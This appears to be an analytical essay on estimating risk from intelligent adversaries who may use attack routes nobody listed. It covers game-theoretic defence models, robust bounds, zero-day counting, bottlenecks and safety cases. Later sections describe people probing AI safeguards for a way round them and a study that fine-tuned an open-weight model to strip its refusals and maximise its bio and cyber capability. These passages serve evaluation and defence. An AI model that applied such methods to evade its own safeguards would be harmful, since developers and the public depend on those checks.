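*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) proposed a model of bioterrorism in which the attacker and defender take turns. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008), an appendix to the committee's report, had already worked out the full mathematics of a three-stage version.

1. The defender invests, for example in vaccine stocks. The sums are so large that she cannot hide them.
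2. The attacker observes the investments and chooses the attack that will do the most expected damage.
3. The defender limits the damage with whatever her earlier investments have made available.

Analysts solve the model by reasoning backwards. For each defence they find the attack that would do the most damage once the defender had responded as well as she could, and then they choose the defence for which this worst result is smallest. Without the third stage, the calculation is

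min over d of [max over a of damage(d, a)],

where d is a defence and a is an attack. Brown and colleagues illustrate it with invented units of damage. The last two columns below compare an attacker who picks at random with one who chooses.

| Defence (cost) | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 (2) | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7.3 | 10 |
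| Option 2 (3) | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Options 1 and 2 (5) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Option 1 halves the damage from attack 2 and reduces the average damage by more than a quarter. But it achieves nothing at this stage against an attacker who chooses his attack, because he uses attack 1. Buying both options does far more than buying either alone, because it leaves him no good alternative.

In the third stage, the defender has a budget of 3 and buys option 2, which gives her two ways to respond after an attack. One reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 by one unit each. The other reduces the damage from attack 2 by two units but does nothing about attack 3. She cannot tell exactly which attack she is facing, so she divides her effort equally between the two responses. The damage from attack 2 falls from 8 to 6.5, and the damage from attack 3 falls from 7 to 6.5. The attacker no longer gains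 by choosing one over the other, and the worst case drops further, from 8 to 6.5.

No expert had to guess how likely each attack was. Instead, the model assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. Another appendix to the National Academies report calls this "at best an approximation" for terrorism. The committee defends the assumption by arguing that if the attacker wants something else, the defender does better than the model predicts. That is correct as long as the attacker has no options outside the table.

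### Working out what the attacker wants

A model that assumes attackers always try to do the most harm may lead a defender to spend heavily on stopping attacks nobody wants to carry out. Standard game theory can represent attackers with other aims, but it usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both sides assign the same probabilities to what those might be. Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for opponents who are trying to conceal information from each other. They instead use adversarial risk analysis, which supports only the defender's decisions and treats her as uncertain about the attacker's aims and beliefs.

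To estimate how likely each attack is, the defender models the attacker's own decision problem. He has a utility for each outcome (a number for how much he values it), an estimate of how likely each attack is to succeed, and a belief about which defence he will meet. She does not know any of these, but she can give each a probability distribution over its possible values. She then draws one set of values at random, works out which attack would be best for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is her probability for it.

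One of their examples concerns undercover marshals on flights. The defender values a day without a successful hijacking at 80 with marshals and 100 without, because marshals are costly. A successful hijacking is worth 0 to her with marshals and 10 without. Marshals reduce a hijacker's chance of success from 80% to 10%. If h is the probability that terrorists attempt a hijacking, her expected utility is

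- with marshals: 80 − 8h
- without marshals: 100 − 72h

These are equal when h = 20/64, or about 31%. She should use marshals if an attempt is more likely than that.

To find h, she draws possible attackers. In one draw, the attacker values a successful hijacking at 90 and not trying at 20. He thinks he would succeed 20% of the time with marshals on board and 80% without, and that there is a 60% chance of marshals. A failed hijacking is worth nothing to him, so trying is worth

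90 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 39.6,

and he tries. Another draw produces an attacker who values success at 70 and not trying at 40, expects to succeed 10% or 60% of the time, and thinks marshals 80% likely. For him a hijacking is worth only 14, so he stays at home. If attackers of the first kind make up more than 31% of the draws, marshals are worth their cost.

The attacker's belief about marshals is the most difficult input, because it depends on how he thinks the defender will reason, which depends on how he thinks she sees him. Rios and Rios Insua model each level of this reasoning for as long as the defender has information about it. They then use a distribution that assumes as little as possible and check whether the choice of distribution affects the result.

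They also reject a shortcut that sets each attack's probability in proportion to its value for the attacker. If two attacks are worth 60 and 40 to him, the shortcut gives the better one a 60% probability. An attacker who knew those values and wanted the most from his attack would use the better one every time. The shortcut brings back part of the random-remainder assumption, because it allows for attackers who keep using inferior routes out of habit.

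Real attackers may not consistently maximise anything. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) drops the assumption that they do, but keeps it for defenders. The calculation also takes a lot of computation because the analyst has to alternate between simulating the attacker and optimising the defence, as *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) explains.

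Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating the attacker's choices directly is complex, especially because the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and similar methods break that judgment into smaller ones and make the shift in risk visible. This supports the committee against Ezell and colleagues on how to structure the question. However, the comparison used illustrative examples, with no record of real smugglers' choices to check them against, so it doesn't show that the resulting forecasts are more accurate.

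### Moves that are not in the game

In all of these models, even a clever attacker can only choose from a fixed list of attack routes. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender can be uncertain about what the attacker wants, believes and expects, but Rios and Rios Insua use the same set of possible attacks at every level of reasoning.

The table of defences can illustrate the effect of leaving out an attack. Suppose there is a fourth attack that nobody listed, which does 9 units of damage whatever the defender buys. A defender using the model would still buy options 1 and 2, expecting them to reduce the worst case from 10 to 5. But the attacker would use the fourth attack, so the worst case would fall by only 1 unit, to 9, instead of by 5. Brown and colleagues call their model conservative because it overestimates the attacker's abilities, but it is conservative only about the attacks in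 the table.

According to a National Academies review of nuclear plant security, a 2006 report questioned whether probabilistic risk assessment could work for attacks on nuclear plants, partly because it is difficult to develop a complete set of scenarios. The 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 shows how a model with too narrow a scope can miss a route. Terrorists checked in the bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. The bag travelled through Frankfurt to London Heathrow, and neither airport inspected it because each assumed that the airport of origin had done so. A model that covered only the ways past Heathrow's own checks would not have included a bag from Malta.

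Game theorists can model players who do not know all the possible moves. In an ordinary game, a player may be unsure what her opponent will do, but she can name everything he might do. Unawareness goes beyond this uncertainty, because a defender who has never thought of an attack route cannot assign it even a small probability.

*Interactive Unawareness*, by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, represents unawareness with several descriptions of the world, some richer than others. A player who lacks a concept reasons within a description that leaves it out. *Games with Unawareness*, by Yossi Feinberg, uses a collection of ordinary games, which includes the real game, the game as each player sees it, and the game as each player thinks the other sees it. In the supplier's update example, the real game has three ways into the network and the defender's game has two. The attacker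 may see all three and also know that the defender sees only two, so he knows which one will be undefended.

Unawareness can also favour the defender, since an attacker may not have thought of every listed route. A new defence can then reveal a route the attacker had missed, just as posting a guard at a side door can alert people to the door.

The most useful extension for risk estimates is in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo. In their model, a player can know that her opponent may have moves she cannot describe, and her version of the game includes a "virtual" move to stand for them. She can give this move a probability and a payoff without knowing what it contains, much as a chess program scores a position without playing out every continuation. The theory shows that a defender can reason consistently about such a move, but it does not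 supply that probability or payoff.

### A game with one unlisted move

The simplest version has one attacker, who makes one attempt. The best listed route succeeds with probability m. With probability q, the attacker also finds an unlisted route, which succeeds with probability u. If he finds it, he uses whichever of the two is better. If he doesn't, he uses the listed one. The risk is therefore

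R = q × max(u, m) + (1 − q) × m.

While m is above u, the unlisted route makes no difference. The attacker ignores it even if he knows about it, so R = m and the list gives the right answer. Once defenders push m below u, the formula becomes

R = qu + (1 − q)m,

and each further reduction in m lowers the risk by only the fraction 1 − q of its apparent benefit. The risk can't fall below qu, even if the defenders close every listed route completely. The table uses an unlisted route that works half the time.

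| Best listed route, m | Risk according to the list | Risk if q = 0.3 | Risk if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Reducing m from 0.6 to 0.1 removes 63% of the risk if q is 0.3 and 30% if q is 0.8, although it appears to remove 83%.

Unlike a fixed leak term, which would add to the risk in every row, the unlisted route adds nothing in the first two rows and then a growing amount, because the attacker turns to it only when the listed routes become worse. A record of attacks from the period when m was 0.6 would therefore contain no unlisted routes.

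The formula also shows when to stop hardening listed routes. Suppose the same money could buy a general measure that makes unlisted routes less likely to succeed, such as closer monitoring inside the network. Once m is below u, lowering m by x reduces the risk by (1 − q)x, while lowering u by y reduces it by qy, provided u stays above m. If q is 0.3, the general measure is the better choice only if it lowers u by more than 2.3 times as much as hardening lowers m. If q is 0.8, it has to lower u by just over a quarter as much.

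In reality u isn't a single known number. If it has a range of possible values, the fraction of the apparent benefit that is real becomes

1 − q × P(u > m),

or one minus the probability that the attacker has found an unlisted route better than the best listed one. The benefit then shrinks gradually as m falls, without a sharp turn at one point.

Keeping q fixed is the more serious simplification. Like the share of searchers in the leak term, q can rise when defenders harden the listed routes, so assessors applying the formula to a proposed defence need the value q would have once the defence is in place.

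### Where the two numbers could come from

Red teams are the most direct source of estimates for q and u. In the fixed-budget search described earlier, with the listed routes closed, the share of teams that find an unlisted route estimates q, and repeated attempts along the routes they find estimate u. The National Academies recommend red teams as a relatively inexpensive way for decision makers "to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents", but warn that they reveal weaknesses without showing how to divide money among defences. The formula could help with that division.

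Assessors will often know only how many teams succeeded, which gives the product qu, but this may be enough to estimate the risk. Suppose 15% succeed and m is 0.1. If every team found a route that works 15% of the time, q is 1 and the risk is 0.15. If 15% of the teams found a route that always works, the risk is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235. The true figure lies between the two, and the gap narrows as the defenders reduce m. When the listed defences are strong, the estimate therefore depends little on whether attackers fail because they find no route or because the route they find rarely works.

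A theoretical model of search can replace the tests, but the answer depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that the attacker examines k unlisted routes whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. All k are worse than the listed route with probability mᵏ, so this is also the fraction of the apparent benefit that is real. Adding up the benefit over all values of m gives a total risk of

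R = (k + mᵏ⁺¹)/(k + 1).

For an attacker who examines one route, reducing m from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the risk from 0.68 to about 0.51, or by 26%. For an attacker who examines three, the risk falls from 0.78 to 0.75, or by 4%. The same defence removed 63% of the risk in the earlier table with q at 0.3. The even spread is a generous assumption about the quality of unlisted routes, and the model assumes that searching requires no resources, so 4% is probably too pessimistic for most targets. Narrowing the range of 4% to 63% requires evidence about what searchers find.

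With adversarial risk analysis, the defender can include that uncertainty in the calculation. In each random draw, the defender could give the attacker an extra, unlisted option with probability q, draw a value of u for it, and let him choose among all his options as before. He might still prefer a listed route, or no attack at all. The share of draws in which he chooses the extra option would be the defender's estimate of how often attackers will use an unlisted route.

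*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* mentions several published uses of adversarial risk analysis, including work on roadside bombs, piracy, online surveillance and cybersecurity. None of its examples involves the misuse of AI models, although that problem has the right structure. An AI company installs safeguards, people who want to misuse the model look for a way round them, and the company responds by closing accounts or changing the safeguards. SaferAI's cyber models hold the defence fixed and use estimates from experts or simulated experts of what attackers will do. This is closer to the approach of Ezell and colleagues.

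Brown and Cox's example suggests that such a model should start with what the attacker can find out before he commits himself. Someone who wants harmful help from an AI model can test whether a request gets past its safeguards before he buys any equipment or approaches any target. He learns a lot this way at almost no cost, which is a reason to defend several routes rather than concentrate on the most likely one.

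How much the company can learn from attackers' searches depends on where the model runs. If attackers have to use the company's own servers, the company could use records of their failed attempts to estimate how many people are searching, how often they find something new, and how both figures change after it closes a route. If the model's weights are public, attackers can download the model and search without the company seeing their attempts. The company would then have to estimate q and u from its own tests, and its testers may search less hard than real attackers.

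## Bounds that hold whatever route is used

A defender who doubts her estimates of what attackers will find can instead look for a limit on the loss that holds whichever route they take. A regulator needs such a limit to decide whether a system is safe enough. Finding one low enough to be useful is difficult. For example, no attacker can destroy more than the defender has, but knowing this does not help her choose a defence.

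### Choosing against the worst distribution

Robust optimization is a way of choosing when the probabilities themselves are in doubt. The defender starts with an uncertainty set, which contains every probability distribution over attacks that she cannot rule out. For each defence, she finds the distribution in the set that gives the largest expected loss. She then picks the defence for which this worst figure is smallest:

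min over d of [max over P in U of E_P(loss under d)],

where d is a defence, U is the uncertainty set, P is a distribution in it and E_P is the expected value under P. Brown and Cox recommended this approach for a defender who does not know what her attacker can find out.

Suppose attackers use either fraud or sabotage, and the defender knows only that sabotage makes up between 10% and 40% of attacks. She can afford one of two defences. The table gives invented losses per attack in millions of dollars.

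| Defence | Fraud | Sabotage | Expected loss at 10% sabotage | At 25% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.25 | 5.4 |

If her best guess is 25%, defence A has the lower expected loss. But its worst case is $6.0 million, compared with $5.4 million for B, so she would choose B under robust optimization. Choosing B over A costs her $750,000 per attack if the guess is right and saves her $600,000 if sabotage makes up 40%.

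The larger the set, the more cautious the method. If the defender could rule out anything above 30% sabotage, the worst cases would be 5.0 for A and 5.3 for B, and she would choose A. If the set contained only her best guess, she would be minimising ordinary expected loss. If it contained every possible distribution, the worst one would put all the attacks on the most damaging option, which gives the same answer as the game against an attacker who sees the defences and wants to do the most harm.

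However, fraud and sabotage are both on the defender's list. To account for unlisted routes, she has to add distributions in which some attacks fall outside that list.

### A share of attacks outside the model

The simplest way to do this is to limit how many attacks can be unlisted and assume nothing else about them. Let E be the average loss per attack on the listed routes, L the largest loss that one attack could cause, and ε the largest share of attacks that could use unlisted routes. Attacks on the listed routes cost E on average and no other attack can cost more than L, so the expected loss per attack is at most

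(1 − ε)·E + ε·L.

The table shows this bound when E is $2 million and L is $1 billion.

| Share of attacks outside the model, ε | Bound on the expected loss per attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million |
| 0.2% | $4 million |
| 1% | $12 million |
| 5% | $52 million |
| 50% | $501 million |
| 100% | $1 billion |

If two attacks in a thousand fall outside the list, the bound is twice the listed estimate. Showing that ε is this small takes many incidents. After 300 incidents with none outside the list, the 95% limit of 3/n used earlier would still allow ε to be as high as about 1%, and the bound would be six times the listed estimate. Lowering it to twice the estimate would take about 1,500 such incidents.

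An obvious objection is that a bound this loose cannot guide decisions. A company whose listed attacks cost $2 million each will not budget for $52 million, and as a forecast the bound deserves to be ignored. It can still help the company choose between defences, though. Suppose one defence hardens the listed routes and cuts E to $500,000. Another leaves E alone but limits the damage from any attack, so that L falls to $600 million. The bounds are equal when

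(1 − ε) × 0.5 + ε × 1,000 = (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 600,

which gives ε ≈ 0.37%. The company doesn't need an exact value for ε. It only has to ask whether it can rule out four unlisted attacks in a thousand, and if it can't, limiting the damage gives the lower bound.

Reducing L can also make the bound much tighter. If the company divides its network into ten parts, each worth $100 million, and no attack can spread from one to another, the bound at an ε of 5% falls from $52 million to about $7 million. Even if every attack were unlisted, the expected loss could not exceed $100 million. These figures hold only if the parts really are separate. An administrator's account that works on all ten would put L back at $1 billion.

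For some harms, nobody can state a useful L. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems could be so destructive that any ε large enough to be credible would give an enormous bound. The formula works best for losses with a natural upper limit, such as the money in an account or the value of a plant.

### When attackers set the share

The bound assigns L to every unlisted attack, so it covers an attacker who finds the most damaging route outside the list. It doesn't cover the attacker's choice between listed and unlisted routes, because the defender fixes ε beforehand.

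Suppose ε is 1% while the listed routes are easy. The company hardens them, and E falls from $2 million to $500,000. If ε stays the same, the bound drops from $12 million to $10.5 million. If the hardening also leads another 4% of attackers to switch to unlisted routes, the bound rises to $50.5 million. The true expected loss may have risen much less, or even fallen, since few unlisted attacks would cause the largest possible loss. But the company can no longer claim a limit of $12 million.

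In the game with one unlisted move, ε is zero as long as the best listed route is better for the attacker than the unlisted one. Once the best listed route becomes worse, ε jumps to q, the probability that the attacker has found the unlisted route. If q is 30%, the bound is about $301 million, even though E is still $2 million. As searching becomes easier, q approaches 1 and the bound approaches L. At that point the list adds nothing, because the company could have stated L without it.

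An ε taken from past incidents therefore relies on the random-remainder assumption, even though the formula looks like a worst case. To be safe, a defender has to use the largest share that could shift to unlisted routes once her defences are in place. For a determined attacker with a good chance of finding such a route, that share may be close to 100%.

### What 99% confidence supports

A similar formula applies to a single safeguard when experts are confident, but not certain, that it is reliable. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derived it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A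 review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware system, so the regulators accepted the software.

Some of the reasoning at the time seems to have been that anyone fairly confident of one failure in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues tested this argument mathematically. Suppose an expert is willing to say only that the failure probability is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. Many distributions fit that statement. The most pessimistic puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and the remaining x on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

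(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy.

This is the ε bound with x as ε, y as E and an L of 1, since the worst that can happen is certain failure. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, the bound is

0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 ≈ 0.0101.

That is about a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. To support a bound of 0.001, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in the 0.0001 figure. Bishop and colleagues consider the result too conservative to be useful by itself.

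Tests without a failure tighten the bound quickly. In the next table, the expert starts out 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. In the last column, the expert also believes there is a 50% chance that the system has no faults.

| Tests without a failure | Bound | Bound with a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
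| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

One successful test rules out a system that always fails. After 50 successful tests, the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about 2% of the time, because it fails often enough to matter but still has a fair chance of passing all 50. Without some belief that the system is faultless, the bound cannot fall below the original 0.0005, however many tests the system passes.

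These improvements require tests that represent real use and a reliable way of recognising failures. Tests can meet these requirements for ordinary demands on a reactor's protection system, but usually not for attacks on a safeguard. If an attacker can find an untested kind of input, the defender is left with the bound in the first row of the table, which is slightly larger than her doubt.

Repeated attempts need separate treatment. With a bound of 0.0101 for one attempt, multiplying as if each attempt were independent would give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success in 100. But the 1% of doubt is about the safeguard, so it doesn't arise afresh each time. The correct bound for 100 attempts under the original statement is

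0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.02.

This holds only if the expert's statement covers every input the attacker might try. If it covers only typical inputs, a hundred attempts may include one with a failure probability far above 0.0001.

### Counting unknown flaws

Another way to get a bound is to avoid probabilities altogether. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit before the defenders know about it. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, in *k-Zero Day Safety*, start from the assumption that nobody can measure how likely such flaws are. They treat every service that a machine offers over the network as if it had one, and count how many different flaws an attacker would need to reach a given asset:

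k = min over q of (number of distinct unknown flaws in q),

where q is any sequence of steps that reaches the asset. Flaws that the defenders already know about count as zero, because the attacker can use them without discovering anything. The minimum means that the attacker can choose the easiest path, so the defender doesn't need to estimate ε.

Two rules determine which flaws count as distinct. If two machines run the same software, one flaw gives an attacker access to both, so it counts once. If a service is not isolated from the rest of its machine, an attacker who takes over the service controls the whole machine without another flaw.

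In the paper's small example, an attacker on the internet wants full control of machine 2. A firewall blocks incoming connections to machine 2, but machine 1 can reach it. Machine 1 runs a web server, a remote login service and its own packet filter. Machine 2 runs the same remote login software. The administrator can leave machine 1's filter in its default state, which accepts every request, or set it to allow only approved addresses to use remote login.

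| Path to machine 2 | Flaws needed with the default filter | Flaws needed with approved addresses only |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on machine 1, then remote login on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remote login on machine 1, then on machine 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then remote login on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Easiest path, k | 1 | 2 |

With the default filter, an attacker can get into both machines through a single flaw in the login software, whereas with the stricter one they also have to defeat the filter. A scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities would rate the two configurations equally secure, since neither has any.

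To calculate k for a larger network, the algorithm works backwards from the asset. It replaces each condition the attacker needs, such as control of a machine, with the exploits that could produce it, and then replaces each exploit with the conditions it requires. It repeats this until only sets of exploits remain, each sufficient to reach the asset. The algorithm counts the distinct unknown flaws in each set and returns the smallest count.

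The number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Wang and colleagues prove that finding k is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Checking whether an attacker needs at least some fixed number of flaws is much easier. With 100 candidate flaws, an analyst who wants to know whether an attacker needs at least three has to consider only the 100 single flaws and the 4,950 pairs, out of about 10³⁰ combinations.

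The count can show that a sensible precaution has backfired. In one of the case studies, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to reach a server, and the administrator wants to add a backup. Controlling both machines then takes one, two or three unknown flaws, depending on where the backup goes. The position that lowers the count to one requires a new opening in the firewall, which gives the attacker a shorter path through a machine with a known flaw. In another case, running different web software on three parallel servers doesn't raise the count, because the attacker has to get through only one of them.

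To turn the count into a probability, a defender has to assume something about how the flaws are related. If an attacker has each flaw independently with probability 0.1, he has two with probability 1% and three with probability 0.1%. But some attackers are much better than others. Suppose 10% of them have any given flaw with probability 0.82 and the rest with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of having two is 6.8% and the chance of having three is 5.5%. Requiring a third flaw adds little protection because most attackers who have two also have the third. AI that finds flaws easily could have a similar effect, leaving k unchanged but making any given k less reassuring.

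The count also depends on the map of the network. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender knows the machines, the services and the connections, including disabled connections that an attacker might restore. They cover only attacks that travel over the network, which leaves out a program planted in advance that needs no connection. In the invented company network from earlier, an analyst who had left the supplier's updates off the map would have calculated k without that path. The method therefore needs a complete map instead of a complete list of attacks. This is real progress, because an administrator can scan a network for machines and services but has no similar way to find attacks that no one has listed.

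Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems, illustrates both limits. It used four zero-day vulnerabilities, so a facility that could withstand three would not necessarily have been safe. One of the four involved USB drives, which carry files between machines that have no network connection. An analyst can represent this by assuming that the attacker already has a foothold on any machine where someone might plug in a drive. But if she also assumes that insiders give the attacker a foothold on every machine, k is zero for every network, and the bound is too loose to help her choose anything.

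### Steps that every route shares

The same reasoning works outside computer networks when every route to a harm passes through one step, the bottleneck. If an attacker can complete that step with probability b, then

P(harm) = b × P(harm | bottleneck passed) ≤ b.

The defender does not need to describe what comes before or after the bottleneck. For instance, if a machine runs only software signed with a secret key, an attacker who wants to run his own program on it needs a valid signature, whether he bribes an employee or breaks into a supplier.

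Some bottlenecks are materials, such as the made-to-order DNA that certain routes to a dangerous organism require. Companies can screen orders for this DNA, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of what AI agents can do in biology, includes stronger screening among its proposed safeguards. It also measures whether agents can help someone evade screening, and recommends that developers suppress this ability in all models. For other abilities with legitimate uses, it suggests tiered access. The stricter recommendation on evasion makes sense because evading screening weakens the limit on every route that depends on the DNA, including routes nobody has listed.

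The weak point is the word "every". Let x be the probability that the attacker can go round the bottleneck. Even if going round always leads to harm, the risk is at most

x + (1 − x)·b = x + b − xb,

which has the same form as Bishop and colleagues' bound. If screening lets through 5% of attempts and there is a 20% chance of a way round it, the bound is 0.24. Improving the screening until it lets through only 1% lowers the bound to about 0.21. Further improvement can never bring it below 0.20, and it may encourage attackers to look harder for the way round.

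Evaluators therefore still need to consider every way around the bottleneck, but this is usually easier than listing every attack route because it concerns only one step. Testers can spend their whole budget trying to obtain the material elsewhere, make it themselves or do without it, and specialists can say which of these would require new science. A bottleneck that depends on physics or chemistry should also be harder to avoid than one that depends on company policy. Still, an attacker may switch to a different harm that doesn't require the material, and the bottleneck does not limit the risk of that harm.

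A costly step is not necessarily a bottleneck in this sense. Touzet and colleagues describe a "bottleneck analysis" for AI and cyberattacks, in which researchers choose representative attacks, identify the most critical steps and measure how much AI reduces their cost. The results help them decide where to focus their work, but don't put an upper bound on total risk unless unlisted attacks need the same steps.

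### Arguments that a model lacks a capability

The missing ingredient can also be a skill. If an attacker lacks a skill and the AI model lacks it too, the model doesn't improve his chances by any route that depends on that skill. Developers use this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines an inability argument as one claiming that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without any safeguards.

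Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks begins with the easiest ways the model could cause harm. For example, the model might let a technical non-expert look for flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests the model on tasks that stand in for this skill, such as hacking exercises. Goemans and colleagues argue that if the model can't help with the easiest scenarios, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in others.

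This lets the developer deal with unlisted routes without having to name the harder ones. It assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. But a model might fail a task that is routine for an apprentice and still do something that few experts can, in which case the easiest scenario for a human attacker is the wrong place to start.

Under the template, the claim that the scenarios are complete needs its own support. The template also separates familiar attacks from novel ones. Because developers may be unable to foresee novel attacks, it relies on monitoring after release, with a plan for responding to what is found and revising the safety case. This division is reasonable when the developer can withdraw the model. When anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer can't effectively recall the model and so has to foresee more before release.

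*Safety Cases* (2024) describes an inability argument in more detail. A red team identifies ways to cause unacceptable harm and designs tasks that the model would have to master before it could cause harm in those ways. The model must fail the tasks even after developers have trained it to do them, and it must remain unable to do them as it learns or as people modify it. The argument also assumes that the red team is competitive with users, and with the AI systems themselves, at finding harmful strategies. A developer who cannot defend that assumption has shown only that the model can't carry out the strategies the red team thought of.

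Inability arguments also expire. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that they would dominate early safety cases and then fail as models crossed dangerous thresholds, after which developers would have to argue that the capability won't lead to unacceptable harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still lists the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This is the strongest form of the argument because it covers changes the developer never considered, but it is also the hardest to support with tests.

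### Searching for a model's ceiling

OpenAI tried to test a claim close to this one in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the released version, but an attacker can change it. So the team trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They call this training malicious fine-tuning.

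The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and added specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

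They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's own services. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 (an open-weight rival) with browsing.

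In cybersecurity, the modified model scored below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. The team tried several other ways to improve the modified model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that it would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public source code on their own computers could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

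These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, mainly because the model added little to what attackers could already do with other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with them. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking important.

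The study is much more informative than a refusal rate, but it doesn't establish an upper bound. The team searched for the model's highest capability, and the best result of a search may be below the true maximum. They acknowledge that they may have fallen short. Their training data was small and contained no examples of real zero-day vulnerabilities, their tools were simple, and they did not try combining gpt-oss with other models or restoring the biological data that OpenAI had filtered out.

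Simple arithmetic shows how fast a developer's lead can disappear. Suppose a developer tries m ways of making a model more dangerous, and after the release outsiders try n more that are about as good on average. If the methods are independent, each of the m + n is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that outsiders find the best one is

n/(m + n).

If the developer tries five methods and outsiders try 95, and each is equally likely to be the best, the chance that outsiders find the best one is 95%. That figure doesn't measure how much better their method would be. OpenAI's extra cybersecurity methods produced only small gains, which suggests that the improvement might have been modest for the model it tested with the techniques of 2025. A developer could use such gains to set a safety margin, and release a model only if its measured ceiling is well below the dangerous level. New techniques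 could still produce gains larger than the margin after the weights are public.

Later work takes a similar view. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an adversary who can retrain a biology model on public data or draw on information inside the model that its normal output doesn't reveal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ordinary tests as a lower bound on the worst case and treats adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. It asks developers to consider everything a later user could do to the model, including merging it with others, compressing it and editing its weights directly. That list can also be incomplete, but there should be fewer ways to change a model than to attack the world.

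### Guarantees for unacceptable events

For the most severe risks, Touzet and colleagues want more than a tested limit. They find that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system either meets or fails. Reactor designers must show that a plant can survive a loss of coolant together with the worst single failure of a safety system. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

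Some argue that certain harms from AI are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require deterministic proofs of safety for these. The aviation rule shows why this could help with unlisted routes, because it covers the loss of one engine from any cause, including causes no engineer has thought of. But it covers only one engine, so it gives no assurance if a flock of birds stops both.

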